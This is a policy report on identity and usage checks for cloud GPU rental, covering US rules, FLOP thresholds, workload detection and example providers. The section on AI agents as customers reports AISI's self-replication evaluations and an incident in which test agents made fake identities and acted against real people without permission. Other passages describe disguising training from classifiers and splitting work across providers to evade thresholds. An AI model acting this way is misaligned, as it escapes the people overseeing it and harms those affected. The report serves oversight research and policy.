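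In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make every American cloud company check its foreign customers. The idea goes back to an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021, during his last days in office. Allison and Triolo explain in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024) that the order followed the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into government networks partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. Industry resistance stalled the plan early in the Biden administration, but President Biden's order of October 2023 revived it and added duties concerning resellers and AI training.

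Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law from the 1970s that is also the basis of American sanctions. Under the proposal, a cloud company would have to:

1. Collect every applicant's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
2. Work out which customers and beneficial owners are foreign, and verify their identities.
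3. Decide in advance what to do when verification fails, and give legitimate customers a way to correct mistakes.
4. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or its last use.
5. Require foreign resellers to make the same checks, and drop within 30 days any that don't.
6. Certify each year that its procedures are up to date, and state how often it failed to verify someone.
7. Report to the department when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

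The department could also order companies to restrict or refuse accounts from particular foreign countries or people.

Companies could choose how to verify customers' identities, and BIS decided against requiring national identity numbers because it considered that too burdensome. A company could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for deterring abuse. BIS refused to exempt small companies as a group because it said attackers could use them too. It left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

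American customers would have to supply the basic data but wouldn't go through verification unless they had a foreign owner or resold to a foreigner. This would give foreign customers a reason to pose as Americans. BIS asked for comments on whether the data it listed would be enough to tell the two groups apart.

Some of the companies and groups that commented on the department's original plan in 2021 argued that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. Others worried about the cost and European privacy law, or expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. BIS estimated the annualised cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate is based on 25 companies and the high one on 1,837, most of them telecoms resellers that may not sell computing.

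Allison and Triolo raise a more basic problem with the reports on AI training. A provider can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but would have to rely on the customer for details such as the model's safety testing. They also mention a group of French experts who warned President Macron that the scheme could expose trade secrets and "reinforce American dominance".

The proposal would have filled the largest gap in the November 2026 rule. An American provider renting chips in Texas to a Chinese company would have had to verify that company's identity and probably report its training run. But the proposal would not have covered the chips Tencent uses in Osaka, because Datasection, which owns them, is a Japanese company.

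Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but the department doesn't appear to have issued one. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks on direct customers are based on Trump's own 2021 order, so his administration could presumably still finish that part of the rule.

### The warning signs of May 2025

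BIS has given companies more informal advice on what should make them suspicious. On 13 May 2025 it published guidance for exporters alongside its policy statement on AI training. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released industry guidance* reports that BIS warned of disguised users, goods rerouted through other countries and misuse of data centres. It told exporters to look at three things in particular:

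- **When the buyer was incorporated.** The United States began restricting advanced chips in October 2022, so a company that appeared soon afterwards may exist to get around the restrictions. Megaspeed split from its parent business in 2023.
- **Who owns the buyer.** An exporter should be able to explain each company in the chain.
- **Whether the data centre could run the chips.** By the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, a buyer of 5,000 needs over 6 megawatts before cooling. If its building has only 1 megawatt, most of the chips are probably going somewhere else.

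A rental company can adapt the last test by asking whether the customer's staff could use the cluster. A customer with three employees who have never trained a model is unlikely to need 2,000 GPUs for itself.

Plenty of honest companies also show these signs, since many AI start-ups and neoclouds are only a few years old. Each sign is a reason to ask another question rather than refuse the customer. But the policy statement makes the signs risky to ignore. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that a sale may need a licence if the seller knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), BIS may also put a foreign company on the Entity List for supporting training for these uses, even if the company broke no rule.

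### Evidence from banking

Banks can afford identity checks, although small banks pay proportionately more. *Anti-Money Laundering* (US Government Accountability Office, 2020) examined what 11 banks spent to comply with the main US law against money laundering. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Checking customers accounted for a little under a third of compliance costs. A small neocloud would probably also pay proportionately more than a large one, since it has to set up a system before it checks anyone.

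Most of the reports that banks file don't lead to an investigation. Europol (2017), in *From Suspicion to Action*, found that European authorities followed up only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports. This is partly because criminals are rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, five of them dangerous, and its checks flag four of the five along with 2% of the harmless customers. It will then report about 204 customers, about 200 of them harmless.

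Banks' reports can still be useful later. The Accountability Office also surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and over 70% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A provider's customer records could similarly help investigators trace a model after someone misuses it, even if nobody noticed anything wrong when the customer signed up.

Vetting customers is also easier for GPU rental companies than for banks, because few customers rent hundreds of chips at once. A provider with 50 such customers can investigate each one, which no bank could do for millions of account holders.

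There is less good evidence on how much crime moves elsewhere. Banks have sometimes closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer companies, because checking each one cost more than the business was worth. Some of those customers then turned to less closely supervised services. A GPU provider could make the same mistake by refusing every start-up from South-East Asia.

Dangerous customers could likewise move to a provider that doesn't vet them, though how easily depends on whether such providers can get chips. The new record-keeping requirements for chip suppliers, which National Law Review describes, may stop a careless provider abroad from expanding. But they are harder to apply to chips the provider already has, and they put no such pressure on careless providers in the United States.

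### When the customer is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening an account, ordering machines and installing software on them. Most agents that rent GPUs will probably work for a person or company with an existing account. AISI has studied a worse case, in which an agent escapes from its developer and rents chips to run copies of itself.

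RepliBench divides this into four abilities: getting hold of the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. It has 20 evaluations, each with several tasks. (AISI gives the total as 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another.) The agents worked in a sealed-off environment that simulated outside services, such as cloud providers, where possible.

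In April 2025 AISI reported that seven leading models were good at using providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency payments, but all failed a simple simulated identity check. AISI concluded that these models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without a human accomplice, but it expected later models to do much better on the check.

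On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient because, if attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to reach it (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). It may still be the right standard for providers, because an agent that fails at one company can try nine others.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. These are combined rates, so they don't show how the models did on the identity check. AISI adds that the tasks are simpler than their real equivalents, and that the models still had trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

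Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents created fake online identities in July 2026 during an AISI cyber test with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. The incident makes it harder to assume that an agent would try to pass a provider's identity check only if someone told it to, though it doesn't show that an agent could pass one.

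A provider can treat ordinary AI agents as users of an account, never as customers. A person or company that has passed the identity check stays responsible for whatever the agent rents, and confirms large orders through a channel the agent can't use. This doesn't stop a human accomplice from passing the check on the agent's behalf. But without any identity check, an agent renting chips with cryptocurrency would only have to complete steps that models could already do well in 2025.

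## Deciding how large a rental triggers checks, and watching how it is used

A provider can investigate only its larger customers thoroughly, so it has to decide how large a rental justifies the effort. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government set a threshold in total FLOP. Customers about to pass the threshold would have to show who owns and runs them and what they want the computing for. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023.

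Egan and Heim designed the scheme for frontier models. They accept that it would miss smaller models that could help with biological weapons, because a threshold low enough to catch those would overwhelm the government with reports about harmless work.

### What a bill reveals

A provider can apply a FLOP threshold without looking at a customer's code or data. It charges by the hour, so its billing system already records which chips the customer had, how many and for how long. It only has to assume a utilisation. For a month on 1,024 H100s at 40%:

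1,024 chips × 720 hours ≈ 737,000 GPU-hours

737,000 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is roughly 1% of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order of 2023.

The assumed utilisation can be badly wrong. Arcee's Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but a provider that assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 4.7 × 10²⁴ from the bill. The bill also doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, 20 models or none. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the total compute as an upper limit on the size of any single run.

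Egan and Heim want providers to set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, a customer with 1,024 H100s would trigger the warnings after about 14 and 23 days and reach the threshold after 28 days. A provider that hadn't finished its check by then would cut off access. A customer with 10,000 H100s would go from the 80% warning to the threshold in 14 hours, so the provider would have to check the customer before the rental began. Egan and Heim think checking that early is realistic, because customers usually negotiate orders that large with sales staff.

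The threshold also needs a time period. A company that runs a chatbot on 80 H100s uses about 10²⁴ FLOP a year without training anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing customers who exceed a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter, and only in countries with a high risk of prohibited uses.

### From keeping records to cutting off service

Heim, Egan and their colleagues propose that providers do more than check identities. Providers would help protect models from theft and record how much computing each customer used. They would also check customers' claims against those records and restrict customers who broke the rules.

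Suppose the law required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a customer used twice that much compute but said it had trained several smaller models. The provider would compare this claim with the pattern of use and ask for evidence if they didn't match. If the customer couldn't explain the difference, the provider would tell the regulator.

The paper sets out how a provider could make this routine:

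1. The provider lists the clusters it rents that could carry out a large training run efficiently.
2. It measures how known jobs behave on those clusters.
3. It uses the measurements to write rules or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
4. It verifies the identity of each customer on such a cluster, asks what the customer is running and compares the answer with the classifier's. A person looks into disagreements and unclear cases.

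Providers can already suspend an account. They could also slow a job down or give the customer fewer chips while someone investigates. But they generally can't block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as ready to use now. Ansari thinks identity checks need more work, mainly because a customer that one provider refuses can spread its work across several others.

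### Telling training from everyday use

During a large training run, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange results with each other in regular patterns and send little over the internet. A chatbot receives questions and sends answers, and its workload rises and falls with the number of users. If a customer claims to be running a chatbot on 1,024 chips that have run at full capacity for three weeks with almost no outside traffic, the provider has good reason to ask questions.

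Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect such measurements to keep their services running well. The paper also cites a classifier that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. But in such tests, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and real customers' work varies more. Heim and colleagues also worry that a 5% error rate is too high if each error could lead to a report to the government.

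*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a newer classifier that does better. It was trained on nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and it reads them once a second without slowing the job or accessing the customer's data. Across 1,404 test runs on nine types of GPU, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others.

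As with banks' reports, most of the alarms could still be false. If customers described 1,000 jobs as everyday use and ten were really training, the classifier would flag about 40 jobs, 30 of them wrongly. A provider could ask the flagged customers for an explanation, but cutting them all off would be unwise.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier by making training resemble cryptocurrency mining, mixing it with other work and adding idle time. On methods of disguise the classifier hadn't been trained on, its average accuracy was still above 90%, but it fell below 90% for five of the 20 groups of methods. On the hardest jobs it ranged from 43% to 87%, so some disguises fooled it more than half the time. Hiding training has drawbacks for the customer, though, and the extra energy it uses is hard to conceal.

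The tests were far smaller than the training runs that matter. None used more than eight data-centre GPUs at once, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. None of the ordinary training jobs included reinforcement learning. A provider that hosts only the part of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts tasks would probably see activity close to everyday use.

On a "bare-metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, so the provider may be unable to trust or even read the chip's measurements. The provider still controls the network and the electricity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached an external probe to a single H200 and recorded its power draw 10 million times a second. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, everyday use of models and non-AI work with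 97% accuracy. This figure doesn't include their attempts to disguise training, and a provider would need to adapt the method to thousands of chips.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would have limited use, because it detects training but not what the model is for. It couldn't distinguish a medical model from one trained to help with biological weapons. It also couldn't by itself enforce the exception for recommender systems in the November 2026 export rule, since companies train those systems too.

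### Comparing thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

The table treats each threshold as a yearly total. The last column shows the maximum number of customers who could exceed it at a provider with 20,000 H100s, if all the chips were rented all year.

| Threshold | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | H100s running all year | Most customers above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 694,000 | $2.1 million | 79 | About 250 |
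| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $21 million | 790 | 25 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $208 million | 7,900 | 2 |

If customers other than the five leading developers rented 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which is a guess, at most 50,000 of those customers could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP a year, 5,000 could exceed 10²⁵, and 500 could exceed 10²⁶. The real numbers would be lower, since some customers would use far more than the minimum. There seems to be no public count of customers at any of these levels.

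Here is what each threshold would catch, counting only the computing for the training itself. (The MiniMax and South-East Asian figures are what a provider would estimate from the bill at 40% utilisation.)

| Training | FLOP | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Just missed | No |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
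| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax's M1 reasoning stage | 3.7 × 10²³ | No | No | No |
| Llama adapted to South-East Asian languages | 1.1 × 10²³ | No | No | No |
| Removing a model's refusals | 4 × 10¹⁹ | No | No | No |

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is low enough to catch frontier training, and a lower one would add little except earlier warning. No threshold for rentals covers developers that train on their own chips, as Google does. Heim and colleagues want extra outside scrutiny of such companies, because the provider and the developer both gain from faster progress and could agree to hide it.

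**For a strong model behind the frontier**, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is almost useless. A threshold of 10²⁵ works better than the table suggests if the provider counts everything the customer runs. Egan and Heim say a developer's total computing may be two to four times what its training run needs. By that estimate, a developer like DeepSeek would use 1.9 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce V4-Pro, which exceeds the threshold. But it could stay under 10²⁵ by running its experiments elsewhere, so 10²⁴ is safer.

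Harmful further training of an open-weight model falls below all three thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ would catch the South-East Asian project, but also anyone who rented a single eight-GPU machine for a year. It would still miss someone removing a model's refusals, which takes less than 1/2,000 of that compute.

The lower thresholds needn't cost providers much. Spending 40 hours of staff time on each of 250 customers a year, at $100 an hour, would cost $1 million. The 20,000 chips would bring in about $526 million a year at $3 per GPU-hour. The burden on customers is harder to estimate, since they would have to disclose their owners and plans and might wait longer for chips.

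Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold. That was plausible in 2023 for a threshold at GPT-4's level. It is less plausible today for a threshold of 10²⁴, because Evo 2 and a start-up's Trinity Large are both close to it.

### What the law has required

The 2023 order set the 10²⁶ line for training runs and also required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. It takes about 101,000 H100s, at their 16-bit speed, to reach that speed threshold. A provider with 32,000 H100s could therefore have hosted a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days without having to report its cluster.

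California's SB 1047 would have put more of the responsibility on whoever operated the cluster. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train one, the operator would have had to:

- get the customer's identity and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records and give them to the state's attorney general on request
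- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

The bill used the same cluster size as the federal order, so most neoclouds would probably have escaped these duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he asked whether to regulate by cost and computing or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." That is a fair objection to using FLOP as the only test of danger, but it is less persuasive against using FLOP to decide which customers to question, because a provider can't evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet.

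No law in force in the United States or the European Union in late 2026 appears to require providers to check customers when their rentals exceed a FLOP threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also regulates developers. Ansari notes that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

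Other laws make some checks necessary. American sanctions forbid providers from serving listed people and companies, however small the rental. The November 2026 export rule gives data centres abroad a reason to identify customers from listed countries, but its threshold isn't based on total FLOP. A provider that wants a FLOP threshold can set one in its terms of service without waiting for a law.

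### Customers who divide the work

A customer can avoid a threshold by using several providers. When American law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports. Congress eventually made the splitting itself a crime.

Heim and colleagues reply that a more capable model usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last one. If the threshold is just above today's largest runs, the developer of the next model would need more than ten providers with enormous clusters. This argument is convincing for frontier models. To repeat Grok 4's run below a threshold of 10²⁶, a developer would need at least six providers, most of them supplying about 32,000 H100s for three months.

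The reply is much weaker at 10²⁴. Training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take ten providers, each supplying just over 300 H100s for three months. If training across so many sites wasted half the computing, it would take about 20 providers. With more than 200 to choose from, a determined developer could probably find enough.

The developer could also avoid those losses by moving the whole run from one provider to the next. With 3,200 H100s, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after about nine days, save the partly trained model and continue elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. A provider could begin a check when someone rents 3,200 chips at once, however short the rental.

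Comparing records across providers would catch more of these cases. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may limit what rivals can share, but note that the government has approved well-designed exchanges of information about cyber threats. They suggest private set intersection, a method that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. Matching names wouldn't help if the customer used a different shell company each time, so providers would also need good ownership checks.

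A government could collect the records instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's FLOP to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year. Providers would not have to exchange data with competitors, but the reports would come too late to stop many runs, since a developer with 10,000 H100s could train a model like V4-Pro in about a month.

Without shared records, a provider could look for regular exchanges of data with other clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains why this may fail. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the gap further to hide the pattern.

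### Privacy and trade secrets

Many customers would object to a provider watching their work, even if it never read their data. The amount of computing alone can be a trade secret. If Google rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor could infer from records of a sudden large training run when to expect a new model. Detailed measurements can reveal more than one might expect. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who worked out a model's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables.

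Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep most measurements to itself and report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also hope "confidential computing" will let customers prove particular facts about a job, such as which safety test they ran, without showing the provider anything else. Some chips already have the necessary hardware, but nobody has fully tested the technique for this purpose.

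Sending records to governments is a harder problem. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report European customers to the customers' own governments. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that critics consider customer checks for cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules, and they think large-scale monitoring of content may not be legal or commercially realistic. Several of them work for Google DeepMind, whose parent rents out chips, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest in the question.

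These objections are strongest against monitoring jobs in detail and much weaker against a FLOP threshold, because the provider can check the threshold using billing records it has to keep anyway.

### Business that moves abroad

Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that losing customers to foreign providers could weaken American cloud companies and leave the government knowing less. They recommended agreeing on common standards with other countries, backed if necessary by a threat to withhold chips.

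The November 2026 rule carries out part of that threat. But it does not cover data centres in the United States, so a barred developer might now have a reason to move its work from Malaysia to Texas. American providers would be well placed to close that gap with their own checks, and would lose fewer customers to foreign competitors than Egan and Heim feared.

This applies mainly to customers from listed countries. An Indian or French developer that wants to avoid questions can still look for a provider abroad that asks fewer of them.

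### Thresholds that go out of date

If algorithms keep improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.3 × 10²⁴ within two years to keep covering models with the same abilities. But by then about eight times as many customers could be above the threshold, most of them doing ordinary work.

Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly. It might even rise if society became better at coping with a particular danger. Regulators will face pressure both to raise it and to lower it. Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for making them.

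Computing used after training is a harder problem. A model often gives better answers if it produces more text before answering, or makes many attempts and combines them. Goemans and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A model could therefore have a dangerous ability even if its training never reached the threshold.

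A threshold on rented chip time would count this computing, since the provider bills for all of it. But it would also count the computing used to run busy chatbots. Goemans and colleagues consider looking for unusual bursts of use, for instance from someone searching large amounts of software for security flaws, but they aren't sure such bursts would stand out. They expect better results from combining signals, such as a sudden increase in computing and a separate warning of misuse. Even then, a customer the provider had already verified might have a good explanation.

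### Vetting practices compared

"Evidence" in this table refers to whether the practice would work against customers who want to avoid it.

| Practice | Frontier training | Strong model behind the frontier | Harmful further training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing ownership | Changes little, since the developers are well known | Could expose a barred developer behind a subsidiary | Changes little unless the customer is already on a government list | Moderate: banks have long experience, but shell companies have often evaded checks |
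| Thorough check above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covers the largest rented runs | Misses almost all | Misses all | Strong on which runs it covers, but no trial shows that it prevents harm |
| Thorough check above 10²⁴ FLOP a year | Adds earlier warning | Covers models like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash unless the developer divides the work | Misses almost all | Strong on which runs it covers, weak on customers who use several providers |
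| Detecting training from power and chip activity | Changes little, since the provider usually knows what the customer is doing | Could expose a customer who lied about its purpose | Detects training but not its purpose | Good in small tests, weaker against disguise and untested on large clusters |
| Pooling records | Helps a little, since few providers have large enough clusters | Makes dividing the work harder | Changes almost nothing | Weak: the case rests mostly on comparisons with banking |
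| Cutting off service | Could delay a run if the law or the contract allowed it | Could stop a run, though the developer may keep saved copies of the model | Works only if something else has raised suspicion | Strong that providers can do it, weak that they would act in time |

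## Three example providers assessed from start to finish

The three providers are invented, but each resembles real companies. The calculations assume H100s at 40% utilisation, so one chip running all year does about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP.

| | Marketplace | Neocloud | Overseas data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Raises occupancy of 2,000 H100s from 60% to 80% | Orders 100,000 chips for one frontier developer | Rents 5,000 H100s to a barred developer |
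| Added computing per year | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 to 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Up to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the renter, little or none worldwide |
| Likely time gained | Minutes at the frontier | Up to three weeks for a developer of Anthropic's size | Anything from nothing to ten months |
| Class most affected | Harmful further training | Frontier training | A strong model behind the frontier |
| Vetting that could change the result | Identity checks, and adding up each customer's chips across owners | A contract that lets the provider suspend a run | Tracing the ultimate parent, then refusing or getting a licence |
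| Most important input | Who the largest customers are | How soon the developer would find other chips | What the renter could get elsewhere |

### A marketplace that fills idle machines

Suppose many owners list 2,000 H100s on a marketplace. Without it they would rent out 60% of the chips, and with it they rent out 80%:

2,000 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 400 more chips at work

400 × 1.26 × 10²² ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year

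This is 1% of the computing that Grok 4 needed, and many customers share it.

Marketplaces rarely publish their occupancy, but some universities do. University of Chicago's *Utilization* reports that a research cluster's scheduler had assigned 73.5% of all installed GPU-hours in the year to date, or 77.7% excluding the time when machines were down. An occupancy of 80% is therefore high but possible. The university cautions that the scheduler records only whether a GPU is assigned to a job, not whether it is busy, so 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is somewhat high if customers leave rented machines idle.

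The 60% starting point is harder to check. SF Compute advertises its resale service with an example in which a reserved price of $3.00 per GPU-hour becomes a "realized price" of $4.29, which fits a customer who uses only 70% of the hours it paid for (3.00 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 4.29). But this example comes from an advertisement, and few owners would have had 40% of their chips idle in early 2026, when providers had sold out. If the owners would have had 75% of their chips in use without the marketplace, it adds only 100 chips.

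Even 400 chips are about 0.002% of the world's stock. If frontier developers gained in proportion, they would move forward by about eight minutes.

Harmful further training needs so few chips that the increase in occupancy hardly matters. Someone who rents 64 chips for a week uses about 11,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of what the marketplace added in a year. At 60% occupancy, 800 chips were already idle, so this person could have rented 64 of them anyway. It matters more whether the marketplace accepts customers whom other providers would refuse. If it takes cryptocurrency from anonymous customers and its competitors don't, even its first few machines could make such training easier.

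For a strong model behind the frontier, the result depends on how many connected chips one customer can hold:

| Chips rented by one customer | FLOP in a year | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 × 10²³ | A biological model at the 2023 reporting threshold, in a year |
| 64 | 8.1 × 10²³ | MiniMax's M1 reasoning stage, in five to six months |
| 400 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in ten months |
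| 1,600 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in six months |

The verdict could change at about 340 chips, enough to train a model like V4.1-Flash within a year, if the chips were in one place or a few well-connected ones. Some marketplaces do offer proper clusters. SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements* sets minimum standards for outside suppliers' clusters on its marketplace, and each cluster must pass the company's tests.

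But a barred developer can probably get 340 chips elsewhere. The November 2026 rule lets a large data centre abroad rent up to 757 H100s to such customers without a licence. The marketplace would therefore matter only in a severe shortage, or to a customer everyone else turns away.

Two checks would deal with most of this. The marketplace could verify every customer's identity, which makes harmful further training riskier for the customer but doesn't reveal what the training is for. It could also add up what each customer rents from all the owners and review anyone above 10²⁴ FLOP a year. With 1,600 chips rented, at most 20 customers could exceed that amount. Reviewing them would cost up to $80,000 a year, assuming 40 hours of staff time per customer at $100 an hour.

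### A neocloud that buys for one frontier developer

Suppose a neocloud orders 100,000 chips, each equivalent to an H100, because a frontier developer has signed a lease for all of them. This size is realistic, since CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI would pay for about 170,000 H100s, and xAI used around 100,000 to train Grok 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

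The developer gets 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, enough for a run like Grok 4's every five months. Much of that is not new to the world. With pass-through between 0.09 and 0.67:

| Pass-through | Extra chips made | Added FLOP a year | Chips taken from other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 9,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 91,000 |
| 0.67 | 67,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 |

In late 2026, even 9,000 may have been too many for the first year, because Nvidia was rationing its chips.

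Pass-through changes the number of extra chips more than sevenfold but has little effect on the frontier as a whole. The five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they got all the extra chips, they would move forward by nine hours to three days. If all the chips taken from other buyers also came from companies outside that group, the gain would be about four days.

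The neocloud can matter much more to its own customer. How much depends on how soon the developer would have found other chips, and on how many it already has. If it finds 100,000 other chips a month later, it can do everything it planned a month later, so the delay is at most a month. The rough formula for months gained gives another limit, because a developer with a large fleet loses only a small part of it. The smaller of the two limits applies:

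| Chips the developer has elsewhere | Replacement found after one month | After five months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1 month | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 5 months | 6 months |

Anthropic had about 1.2 million chips at the end of 2025, so a neocloud of this size could have sped it up by at most three weeks. The verdict is the opposite for a developer that has 300,000 chips or fewer and would have to wait more than two months.

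A wait that long is plausible, because in early 2026 customers had already booked new capacity about five months ahead. The cluster also needs about 125 megawatts before cooling, based on the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis's typical lease is only 50 or 100. Smaller orders can be filled much faster. ServerNews reports that Datasection, the Japanese company that supplies Tencent, signed its first large contract in July 2025 and had the equipment for 5,000 B200s in Japan by August. A developer might therefore replace the neocloud's capacity with several smaller orders, if it could manage training across several sites.

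Identity checks would change nothing here, because everyone knows who the developer is. The neocloud could instead write conditions into the lease, such as requiring tests for dangerous abilities before the developer starts a larger run, and reserving the right to suspend service if the developer skips them. But the developer could sign with a competitor instead, so the neocloud's leverage is limited to the delay shown in the table, which is three weeks for a developer of Anthropic's size.

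Whether the gain counts as a harm depends on which side one takes in the disagreement described at the start. Four days should matter little to someone who worries about the pace of the whole frontier. Someone who worries about one careless developer has more reason for concern, because a neocloud that rents to a small, careless frontier developer could bring that developer's next model forward by months (see the table).

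### An overseas data centre with a barred customer

Suppose a data centre outside the United States rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer that can't legally buy them. The chips supply about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. The developer could train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in eight weeks, but it would need eight years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

The British neocloud Nscale had a customer of almost exactly this size. ByteDance rented 2,304 B200s from Nscale in Norway, equivalent to about 4,600 H100s, and brought in nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) explains that ByteDance signed through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting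 document described Spring only as a significant customer.

The Financial Times later reported more deals. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, Nscale had agreed to supply Chinese customers with at least 30 megawatts, worth about $3 billion. Tencent was to get around 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia from early 2027. These figures come from internal documents and unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA* says the agency couldn't immediately verify them.

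If the invented data centre turned its customer away, somebody else would probably rent the chips, so the total computing power in use would barely fall. How much the customer gains by renting there, or loses by being refused, depends on what it could get elsewhere.

A company like ByteDance has had many alternatives:

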